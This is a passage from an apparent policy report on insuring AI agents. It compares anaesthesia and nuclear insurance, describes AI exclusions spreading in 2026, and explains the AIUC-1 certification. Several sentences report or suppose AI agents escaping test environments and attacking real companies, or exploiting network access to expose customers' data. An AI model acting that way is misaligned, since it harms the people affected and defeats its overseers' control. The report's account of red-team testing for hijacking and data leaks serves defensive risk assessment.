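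A safeguard that creates a shared risk can still be worth having. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million in a cyberattack, so their expected losses total $20 million a year. They all install the same security software, which halves those expected losses. Once in 200 years, however, a faulty update costs each company $200,000. This adds an average of $1 million a year, so the software still saves $9 million a year. But an insurer covering all the companies now has to be ready for a single $200 million loss.

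If the companies split evenly among four equally good products with unrelated faults, an update failure would happen about four times as often, but each would cost only $50 million. The average cost would be the same, and the insurer would need much less capital. An insurer could encourage this by giving the discount for any product that passes a test and by tracking how many customers rely on each one.

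The same applies to the filters and monitoring tools that protect agents. If every deployer earns its discount by using the same company's filter, an error in that filter could expose all of them at once. Human reviewers are slower and also make mistakes, but a faulty update cannot disable the reviewers at 1,000 retailers.

### What a premium can and cannot change

A deployer can choose its provider but cannot stop that provider from releasing a faulty model. Similarly, Merck could not have secured M.E.Doc's update system, however much its insurers had charged. Basing deployers' premiums on their settings therefore has almost no effect on the probability of a shared failure, *q*.

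Insurance pricing can reduce *B*, the damage when a failure happens. In the earlier example, suppose a discount leads every deployer to set a spending limit that cuts its loss in a shared failure from $1 million to $400,000. The standard deviation of the average loss then falls from $98,500 to $38,800. A backup model or human approval of large payments could help similarly. But an insurer that excludes provider failures has no financial reason to reward a setting that mainly limits the damage from those failures.

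An insurer that covers these failures could charge deployers more if they use the provider that most of its customers use. That would encourage some of them to switch, which would reduce the loss from any one provider's failure, although the benefit would be limited because different providers' models make similar mistakes. A competing insurer with fewer customers on that provider could also offer those deployers a lower price.

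To reduce *q*, the provider must test its updates more carefully, and it has more reason to do so if it pays for the damage. According to Xu and colleagues, however, providers often disclaim responsibility for their customers' consequential losses. An insurer that has paid a claim can generally recover only what its customer could have recovered, so the disclaimer may also protect the provider from the insurer. The cost of a bad update then falls on deployers and their insurers, who could not have prevented it.

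## Anaesthesia and nuclear power, where insurers worked to reduce harm

It is unclear whether cyber insurers have made their customers safer. Insurers' record looks better in anaesthesia and nuclear power, where serious accidents became rarer while insurers helped with safety work. But doctors, engineers and regulators were working on the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

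### What anaesthetists found in insurers' files

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up only 3% of the doctors that US malpractice insurers covered, but injuries to their patients accounted for 11% of payouts, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). Anaesthetists' premiums rose sharply. Serious accidents were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from its own, but insurers had files on accidents at many hospitals. In 1984, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began collecting information from these files.

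A closed claim is one that the insurer has finished handling. Its file typically contains the hospital's records, statements from the staff involved, experts' opinions and the amount paid. Practising anaesthetists volunteered to visit the insurers, read the files and record each case on a standard form. The project's investigators then checked the volunteers' judgements about what had caused the injury and whether the care had been adequate. The database did not identify the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, which probably made insurers more willing to take part. By 1999, the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

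The files showed patterns that a single hospital could easily have missed. Among the first 900 claims were 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although the staff had responded appropriately. The researchers suspected that ordinary chest compressions had sent too little blood to these patients' brains, and they recommended giving adrenaline early.

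Breathing problems caused many more of the deaths and brain injuries. Some patients had not received enough air, and in others the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two devices that came into use in the mid-1980s could reveal these mistakes in time. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures exhaled carbon dioxide, which is missing if the tube is in the gullet. The ASA considered the project's findings when it wrote standards requiring this kind of monitoring. Cheney says the project provided the only substantial national evidence at the time, but does not claim that the standards depended on it.

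An insurer also helped to start an earlier set of standards at Harvard. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) traces them to questions from Harvard's malpractice insurer about whether major accidents were preventable. The standards were mandatory at nine teaching hospitals, and the original 1986 journal article reports that the expected resistance never appeared.

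### Discounts for monitoring

Insurers then began charging less to anaesthetists who followed the standards. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes discounts of 20% in Alabama and Louisiana and 25% in Kansas. A Texas insurer introduced a 6% discount in 1987 and later raised it to 25%.

The first agreement of this kind was in Massachusetts, where a state-controlled insurer offered a discount of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy. It also lowered the profession's risk rating as claims improved. By July 1990, an anaesthetist who followed the standards paid about $13,800 a year, compared with about $24,300 at the old rating. About two-thirds of that saving came from the lower rating and the rest from the discount.

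From 1975 to mid-1987, the Massachusetts insurer received six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, none of them against anaesthetists in the programme. From January 1988 to February 1990 it received two, compared with the 13 to 17 expected at the earlier rate. But claims usually arrive some time after the injury, so many of those reported in 1988 should have come from operations before the agreement. The sudden drop may mean that care had started to improve before then.

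In Colorado, the insurer published safety guidelines without requiring anaesthetists to follow them or offering a discount to those who did. Claims against the anaesthetists it covered fell anyway, and the insurer credited the guidelines. Doctors may have needed good advice more than a financial reason to follow it.

### How much credit insurers deserve

Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many experts consider the Closed Claims Project and mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, a major cause. The size of this fall is uncertain. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a claim that the rate fell to 1 in 200,000, but notes that nobody presented data to show that the improvement was statistically significant. In *Anesthesia safety*,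 Lagasse (2002) reviewed death rates published between 1966 and 2000 to ask whether the specialty's reputation for safety was a "model or myth".

It is difficult to decide which deaths to count, because a frail patient may die after an operation for several reasons. A study that counts every death the anaesthetic contributed to can report a rate several times higher than one that counts only deaths it caused.

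Timing is a bigger problem for the insurers' case. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies. In developed countries, deaths fell from 357 per million before 1970 to 32 per million in the 1980s and 25 per million in 2000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Deaths related to anesthesia in developing countries remain high*. The Closed Claims Project began in 1984, so on these figures it cannot explain most of the improvement. However, the figures combine countries that count deaths differently, and the decline in the US may have come later.

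Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. This does not prove that there were fewer severe injuries. For example, the share would fall by the same amount if an insurer's severe claims stayed at 56 while its minor claims rose from 44 to 119. Cheney raises this possibility, but thinks that falling premiums suggest a real reduction in severe injuries. Premiums also fell for other doctors in some places, which weakens his argument a little.

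The best evidence that the monitors helped is that claims for inadequate ventilation and misplaced tubes, which they can detect, became less common among the most severe cases. Claims involving patients whose windpipes were difficult to reach, which the monitors do little to prevent, stayed fairly constant. Better training in general should have reduced both. Cheney warns that claims files cannot prove what caused the change, and better drugs may also have contributed.

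Even if the monitors accounted for most of the reduction in harm, insurers were only one reason that hospitals adopted them. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* also mentions well-designed devices, research on anaesthetic accidents in the late 1970s and a 1982 television documentary called "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". The cost of malpractice insurance was another influence, because it led to the discussions that produced Harvard's standards.

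The profession also paid for the Closed Claims Project, entirely through the ASA. An executive at Harvard's insurer gave most of the credit to anaesthetists and their safety foundation, although he admitted this was "without benefit of scientific analysis" (Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*). Insurers' files, questions and discounts seem to have helped a profession that already had good reasons to improve.

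### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Nuclear insurers faced much larger but far rarer accidents. US electricity companies refused to build nuclear plants until someone limited their possible losses, and Congress did so with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Each operator must buy private insurance for its site, and this pays first after an accident. If it runs out, every operator of a US reactor must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

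Suppose the first layer is $500 million and 90 reactors can each be charged up to $150 million. Victims would then have up to $14 billion available. An operator with a perfect safety record could owe $150 million for another company's mistake, so it has a strong reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

Europe's Paris Convention relies more on governments. It provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the convention's member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

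Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends the cap on liability. A company that goes bankrupt never pays its full liability, so a high cap with compulsory insurance can make it responsible for more of the damage than unlimited liability would, even though a cap might seem to make operators careless. Trout also favours making one party liable regardless of fault, as nuclear law does with the operator, because this reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to insuring each plant.

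### Inspectors and a mutual insurer

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has a monopoly on covering US nuclear plants' liability to the public. It regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. Trout argues that insurers in competitive markets underinvest in this kind of advice because rivals can copy it and customers who dislike it can leave. ANI has neither problem, since operators must buy insurance and cannot get liability cover elsewhere.

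Nuclear accidents were too rare for insurers to set premiums from past claims, so they worked out how accidents might happen and estimated how likely each step was. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government report of the time put the figure at once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every 200 years, compared with one every four years under the insurers' estimate. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude, although it could still have been several times too high or too low.

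In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The accident showed operators how much they could lose from damage to their own plants, much of it uninsured. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) to share their losses. NEIL requires its members to join INPO and therefore to accept its inspections. INPO also collects reports of incidents and passes on the lessons.

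Nuclear operators with good safety practices got discounts on their premiums, but the discounts may not have been their main reason for taking care. If a plant paid $2 million a year for insurance, a good inspection that cut this by 40% would save it $800,000. A typical large reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, worth $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, so avoiding one day's shutdown would be worth more than the year's discount.

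INPO could also put pressure on managers directly. Trout describes a power company that had ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This probably frightened other executives more than a higher premium would have.

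Serious incidents have since declined sharply, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. At one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have had about ten, yet no US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. (The insurers' estimate may have included less severe incidents, in which case the contrast is weaker.)

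The insurers' share of this success is much harder to establish. The NRC inspected the same plants throughout and tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator faced the regulator, INPO and the insurers at once, so researchers cannot compare these plants with similar ones that insurers did not inspect. Operators may also have heeded INPO's warnings partly because the NRC could shut a plant down. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

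### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Five conditions seem to have helped in these industries, though anaesthesia met the first only in part.

| | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition between insurers | In some states | Yes | No |
| Shared accident records | Yes | Yes | Only beginning |
| A body able to set standards for its members | Yes | Yes | Not for deployers as a group |
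| Slow-changing technology | Fairly | Yes | No |
| Losses that someone notices and must pay for | Mostly | Yes | Some |

Dozens of insurers covered anaesthetists, but some had little local competition. The Alabama insurer in Turpin's survey covered about 90% of anaesthetists working outside the state's university hospital. The Kansas insurer belonged to doctors, who had an interest in both safer care and lower premiums. A deployer of AI agents can more easily turn to an insurer that asks fewer questions, or rely on the silent cover in its existing policies.

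A mutual could solve part of this problem, and Trout and colleagues suggest one for the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies resemble the nuclear operators in that they are few and an accident at one could damage public trust in all of them. A mutual might press them to test updates more carefully, which deployers' premiums cannot do. It would have less influence over how a retailer sets up its refund agent. Retailers, hospitals and banks would also find it harder to inspect one another, because they use agents for such different work.

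Shared records are more feasible. Trout and colleagues say that US law already allows insurers to pool claims data, and that some large brokers have started programmes to share information. The main obstacle is competition, as it was in cyber insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurers may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident, which was unlikely with a reactor meltdown.

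AI insurers could have better data than the Closed Claims Project in one respect. Cheney's team knew how many claims there were but not how many anaesthetics doctors had given, so it could not calculate the risk of injury. Software can count every task an agent performs, which would let an insurer compare failure rates with and without human sign-off, provided it allowed for differences in the work.

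The ASA could write standards that working anaesthetists respected, and Harvard's department could make its own standards mandatory. INPO had similar authority over nuclear operators. But deployers of AI agents have no common profession or training. Outside organisations can write standards for them, but an insurer may have to apply most of the pressure to follow those standards.

A more serious difficulty is how fast AI agents change. An anaesthesia claim usually took about five years from injury to closure, which was acceptable because patients' lungs and breathing tubes changed little in that time. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents complete a cycle of development, use and learning in about eight months, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. If a claim took five years to close, the agent it concerned would be about seven cycles out of date.

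Investigators can rerun an AI accident, as Anthropic did when it tested newer models on a simulation of the PyPI incident. Nobody could repeat a fatal operation with a pulse oximeter attached to see whether the patient would have lived. Insurers could retest a failed agent with a spending limit or an approval step and learn within days whether that change would have prevented the loss. These tests would be most useful for failures that depend on the agent's own decisions, and less useful for those that depend on how people react to it.

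Some AI losses, such as a wave of fraudulent refunds, are as hard for a deployer to ignore as a damaged reactor. Wrongly refused refunds are easier to ignore because few of those customers will file a claim. Cheney points out that some injured patients never filed claims either, but families had a strong reason to ask about a death or brain injury during routine surgery, and the payouts motivated insurers to find the cause.

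## Insurers' exclusion of AI losses

Insurers can influence how a business runs its agents only if they pay for some of the damage. In 2026, many US insurers got permission to stop covering AI losses under their ordinary business policies, and some started to do so.

### Why silent cover worries insurers

Few deployers deliberately bought cover for their agents. A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures people or damages their property, whatever tools it was using, so it covers harm caused by AI unless the wording excludes it. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that directors' and officers' insurance may also pay when investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, and that cyber or property insurance may pay when a logistics platform fails. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the hypothetical example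 of an agent that accidentally leaks its login credentials to an outside service, which could lead to a cyber claim.

Insurers did not charge for the AI losses that their existing policies happened to cover. Suppose 300 retailers with such policies start using AI agents that issue refunds without human sign-off. Their insurer's expected claims rise by $6 million a year, but it collects no extra premium and may not know that the retailers use agents.

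Insurers also struggle to work out the most they could lose. According to Chubb, one of the largest insurers, a single AI incident often triggers several policies at once, including cyber, crime and general liability. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could approve thousands of products with the same fault before anyone noticed. Insurers fear a correlated loss across many customers, and they learned from NotPetya how expensive silent cover can be.

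### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording. About 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on its forms, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. From January 2026, insurers could add three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI to their general liability cover. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

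The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. An agent that runs on a large language model meets this definition even if it is used to move money.

For the exclusion to apply, a loss only has to "arise out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer might refuse the whole claim. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

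The ISO forms would make little difference to the refund agent, because bad refunds cost people money without injuring anyone or damaging property. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley could matter much more, because it was designed partly for errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial harm from faulty services. Berkley also designed it for directors' and officers' and fiduciary policies. Fehling, Levine and colleagues describe it as the first "absolute" AI exclusion. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, it bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI.

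State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion and wanted the option for later.

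### Cyber insurers reword their policies

Cyber insurers have been more reluctant to exclude AI. In August, Carrier Management (2026) published a Reuters report that insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their policies after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked real companies. Insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI.

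The wording of cyber policies needs clarifying because most assume that a loss starts with a security failure, such as someone getting into a system without permission. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might instead exploit one and expose customers' data. That loss doesn't clearly fit the assumption, because there is no hacker and the company let the agent in.

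QBE says its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. But Reuters also reported that some in the industry were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not count as a cyber loss. Losses from a refund agent that approves thousands of bad claims could easily go uncovered for this reason.

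Insurers can also limit AI cover without removing it. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that draft wording at Beazley and QBE would cap payouts for certain AI losses at about 10% of a policy's value. Beazley said it had not added the wording to any active policy, and QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

### How many policies exclude AI?

The most detailed figures on AI exclusions come from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Nobody seems to have counted how many policies now exclude AI.

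*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 records, but they do not establish the headline's claim. Each record shows that an insurer may use an exclusion in a particular state. One insurer could therefore account for dozens of records without adding the exclusion to any policy, and one record could lead to thousands of policies with the exclusion.

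Some policies contain the exclusions. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on them. In July, however, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Carrier Management (2026). A think-tank report in September found that most insurers were still silent on AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

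Insurers' treatment of AI losses also varies by type of insurance. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either explicit wording on AI or absolute exclusions (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Overall, the evidence suggests that exclusions were spreading quickly in 2026 but had not yet replaced silent cover.

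### Why the public data say little about deployers

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI losses partly because they lack useful data. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which deepfakes and copyright disputes dominate and deployers barely appear.

This doesn't mean that deployers' agents rarely go wrong, because incident databases depend heavily on what people notice and report. Systems for making images, video or voices now account for around half of the reports in the public AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies them. A fake video of a politician is more likely to make the news than a wrongly refused refund. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page warns that reporting is voluntary and the sample is therefore biased.

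The tracker also shows that a shrinking share of incidents comes from AI systems that lack ability or robustness. That would happen even if such failures became more common, provided deepfakes increased faster. If failures rose from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would fall from 40% to 20%.

Even identifying the deployer can be difficult. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assigns 1,901 incidents to the organisations that provided or deployed the AI, based on incident records and news articles rather than the databases' own labels. In one case, the AI Incident Database had listed hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta. The study's two coders agreed less often about deployers (scores of 0.66 to 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) than about providers (0.86 to 0.92).

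Court records have a different gap, which *Visible to the Court* (2026) shows by comparing recorded incidents with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Many disputes over such failures probably end in a private settlement or never reach a lawyer. An insurer would need to understand the losses from these failures to price an agent's settings.

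Estimates of the number of lawsuits also differ. Trout and colleagues say that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. But Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a total of just over 700 generative AI suits from 2020 to 2025. The two sources are presumably using different definitions of an AI lawsuit. Both report that the number more than doubled in 2025, so the growth is better established than the total.

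Insurers may learn little about agents from most of these suits. In the smaller count, patent and copyright claims make up 23% of cases, and these often concern how a company built its model. This may be changing, as an analysis by the consulting firm J.S. Held found that lawsuits were focusing more on how systems behave after deployment (reported in Carolino, 2026, *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*). Insurers may also know of losses that the public doesn't. In a 2026 Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

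### Are incidents becoming rarer?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage. It combined several public sources into an index of incidents and another of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and usage rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

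Trout and colleagues, who report the estimate, say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. They also warn that the indices combine very different things. The usage index draws on message counts, business spending, and tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An agent may process far more tokens than a chatbot to finish one task, so a shift from chatbots to agents could make AI look safer per token even if no task became safer.

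Even if the estimate is right, an insurer whose premiums don't rise with usage would still face four times as many incidents. Incidents may also be getting more costly. Trout and colleagues contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with more recent lawsuits over deaths. An 80% fall in the incident rate would leave expected losses per unit of use unchanged if the average incident became five times as costly.

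### Why old claims lose their value

Better records would help, but insurers could not rely on them for long. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Businesses will give agents larger jobs as the agents improve, so last year's claims will involve different work and different models from those being insured now.

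Even for a single model, a large insurer would struggle to collect enough claims to set a price. If it covered 1,000 retailers whose refund agents act alone, it would expect about seven claims in four months, and chance could easily make that four or nine. By the time it had enough claims, the retailers would probably be using a different model. Some of what it learned might stay useful longer, such as how often human reviewers catch a bad refund. But a newer agent's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the insurer would have to keep checking that rate too.

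### What a deployer does without cover

An exclusion applies to all configurations alike. The insurer will not cover a loss from a refund whether or not a human approved it, so it has no reason to ask about approval. The deployer may still have a strong reason to be careful, because it bears the loss.

The table shows the refund retailer's average yearly cost, including $15,000 for sign-off when the retailer uses it. The capped policy pays up to $500,000 per loss.

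| | Agent acts alone | A human signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover, with no charge for AI | $0 | $15,000 |
| Silent cover with a $500,000 cap | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| AI excluded, retailer can pay for all its losses | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| AI excluded, firm has assets of $200,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Explicit cover priced on the setting | $28,000 | $17,800 |

Under silent cover, the retailer has no financial reason to pay for sign-off. If the policy excludes AI losses, sign-off is worthwhile for a retailer that can pay for those losses itself. An exclusion therefore improves safety more in this case than cover that doesn't depend on the agent's settings. The cap also gives the retailer a reason to pay for sign-off, but not a strong enough one.

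However, the incentive an exclusion creates depends on the retailer estimating its risk accurately. Sign-off saves the uninsured retailer only $3,000 a year on average, so the retailer will leave sign-off disabled if it underestimates the risk by a fifth. An insurer that priced the setting would estimate the risk for the retailer, perhaps more accurately.

The retailer also has to know that it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, says that many businesses have lost AI cover without realising it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in saying so, but it's plausible, since few managers read every change to a policy at renewal. A retailer that didn't know would take as little care as an insured one, but would have to pay for any loss itself.

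An exclusion still leaves the small firm with no reason to pay for sign-off, since it can lose only $200,000. If its agent causes $1 million of harm to other people, they will go without at least $800,000 that silent cover might have paid. Small firms were often uninsured against AI losses even before the ISO forms took effect. Relm Insurance's *Risk Wrap 025* cites a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which nearly 90% of companies with fewer than 20 employees had no cover for generative AI risks.

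A broad exclusion may also discourage deployers from keeping detailed logs of their agents' actions, which would help everyone understand what went wrong after a loss. If an insurer must prove that a loss arose from AI, as Merck's insurers had to prove that their war exclusion applied, it could use those logs as evidence against the deployer's claim.

### Does the retreat slow adoption?

Allen argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing from it, which threatens to slow innovation and adoption. He wants the government to help an AI insurance market develop. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. In another survey they cite, over 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI. Neither result shows that better insurance would have changed how businesses used AI.

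The refund agent shows when Allen's concern would be justified. Suppose the agent saves the retailer $30,000 a year before counting sign-off and losses. If the retailer's insurance excludes AI losses, the agent is still worth running on average, but a cautious owner may refuse to risk losing $400,000. Priced insurance would remove that risk for another $800 a year, so the lack of a policy would prevent a useful deployment.

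If the agent saved only $10,000, a retailer with silent cover would run it without sign-off, even though it causes an average of $20,000 of losses. An exclusion would lead the retailer to drop the agent, so slower adoption would be an improvement in this case.

Trout and colleagues defend exclusions as a healthy correction that reduces moral hazard and protects older kinds of insurance from losses they were never priced for, but add that exclusions alone leave businesses without help. Lam defends the ISO forms on the related ground that an underwriter who cannot exclude AI may refuse to insure the business at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* accepts that AI adoption may slow for a time, but expects insurers' caution to push AI companies towards clearer safety standards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an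 article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should encourage risk management directly instead of excluding AI.

A narrower exclusion could itself encourage safer configurations. If it applied only to agents that pay out large sums without human approval, a retailer could keep its cover by requiring that approval. The insurer would have to check the setting, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, but would not need to know exactly how much the approval reduces losses.

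Competition may also limit how long blanket exclusions last. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Claims Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge extra for AI instead. Lyons recalls that insurers responded to silent cyber cover with both exclusions and separate cyber policies. A few insurers already sell separate AI policies, but these are hard to sell to anyone who believes they already have the same cover at no extra charge. A retailer with silent cover would have no reason to spend $17,800 a year on sign-off and an explicit policy, so insurers may have to exclude AI from their older policies before they can charge according to its settings.

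## Insurance tied to the AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. A company whose agent meets the standard can buy insurance against the agent's mistakes. When AIUC launched in July 2025, it said the cost and availability of this insurance depended directly on audit results, with better terms for safer systems, according to Insurance Journal. This is close to charging deployers according to how they run their agents, but how close depends on what the audit examines and how much the results change the price.

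### How an agent earns the certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. The company seeking certification first chooses which agent to submit and fixes any obvious gaps in its safeguards. AIUC then attacks the running system with thousands of simulated scenarios, each modelled on a real AI incident. For example, it tries to trick the agent into leaking data or using a tool it shouldn't. An outside auditor examines the company's policies, settings and records.

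AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the recurring technical tests itself, and issues the certificate after reviewing all the evidence, according to the *Response to Consultation* it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the technical tests take place at least every three months (Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*).

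AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC described its partners only as "the world's most trusted insurers".

### What the standard requires

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear counts 130 specific controls, half mandatory and half optional.

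Six requirements call for testing at least every three months. The tests cover attempts to hijack the agent, harmful answers, answers on subjects outside its job, invented information, unsafe use of tools, and any other serious risks the company has identified. Software can change overnight, so three months is a long gap between tests, but quarterly testing is much better than a yearly questionnaire.

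Many of the other requirements concern paperwork. A company needs written plans for dealing with a security breach, a harmful answer or a costly made-up answer, and each plan must name the people responsible. It must also list the changes to its agent that need formal approval, such as a new model or the removal of a filter, and test those changes itself before they go live. If a retailer raised its agent's refund limit the day after a quarterly test, its own staff might be the only people to check the change until the next test three months later.

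In 2026, AIUC added two rules for agents that write code. One recommends that companies scan what users type for passwords and access keys, keep these secrets out of the code the agent writes, and store them securely. The other encourages safer code; for example, the agent should check that a software package exists before adding it to a program. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can publish malicious software under one of those names.

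AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate the standard. A company seeking certification would have to show that its agent can use only approved payment tools, that refunds are limited in number or value, and that it records every use of a tool. A tester would then try to make the agent break these restrictions. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which the company may leave out.

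The retailer in the earlier example could therefore earn the certificate without human sign-off. AIUC also treats some other forms of human oversight as optional, including a system that flags risky outputs for review and a way for users to interrupt the agent. It argues that companies should choose controls to suit the job, and that a low limit on payments may sometimes work as well as a human reviewer. That is reasonable for an agent that refunds $20 at a time. But because sign-off is optional, an insurer can't tell from the certificate alone whether a deployer uses it, and in the example sign-off cuts the expected loss by 90%.

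### What ElevenLabs insured

In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to have an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents. Businesses use its ElevenAgents platform to build agents that answer customers' calls, make sales and schedule appointments. ElevenLabs says the platform powers more than three million agents. To earn the AIUC-1 certificate, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

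The only example ElevenLabs gives of what a business can now insure against is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The company doesn't name the insurer or disclose the premium, limit or exclusions, and it leaves unclear who could claim. If a clinic's voice agent gave a patient the wrong appointment time, the policy might pay the clinic, or it might pay only if the clinic or the patient made a claim against ElevenLabs. The announcement also gives no pass rates for the tests, although Limebear says the process produces them for each category.

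These details determine whether the policy gives anyone a reason to run agents more safely. A $50 million policy that excludes most financial losses would have little effect on a business whose agent handles payments. A policy held only by ElevenLabs would give ElevenLabs a reason to improve its platform, but would influence the businesses that use it much less.

### The platform and its customers' settings

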